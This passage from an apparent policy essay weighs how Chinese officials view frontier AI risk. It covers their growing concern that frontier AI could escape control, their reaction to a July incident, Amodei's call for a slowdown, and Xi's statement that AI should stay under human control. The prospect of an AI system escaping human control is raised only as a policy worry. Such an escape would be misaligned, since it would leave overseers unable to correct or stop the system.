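On present evidence, the third reading is the strongest, though there is some truth in the first. Chinese officials and experts increasingly share the American concern that frontier AI could escape control, but they haven't adopted the proposal to slow it down. Events seem to raise concern in China far more effectively than American appeals do. The July incident caused alarm in the Party's own publications within days, whereas Amodei's call for a slowdown, which included a demand for chip restrictions, drew accusations of a new Cold War.

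The third reading describes what Chinese leaders want while they think they can have both speed and control. Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control. If he meant that literally, it would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control. So far he hasn't had to choose between that principle and a more powerful model. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory forced him to choose, he could order a halt without a vote in parliament or a change in the polls, and foreigners might have very little warning.
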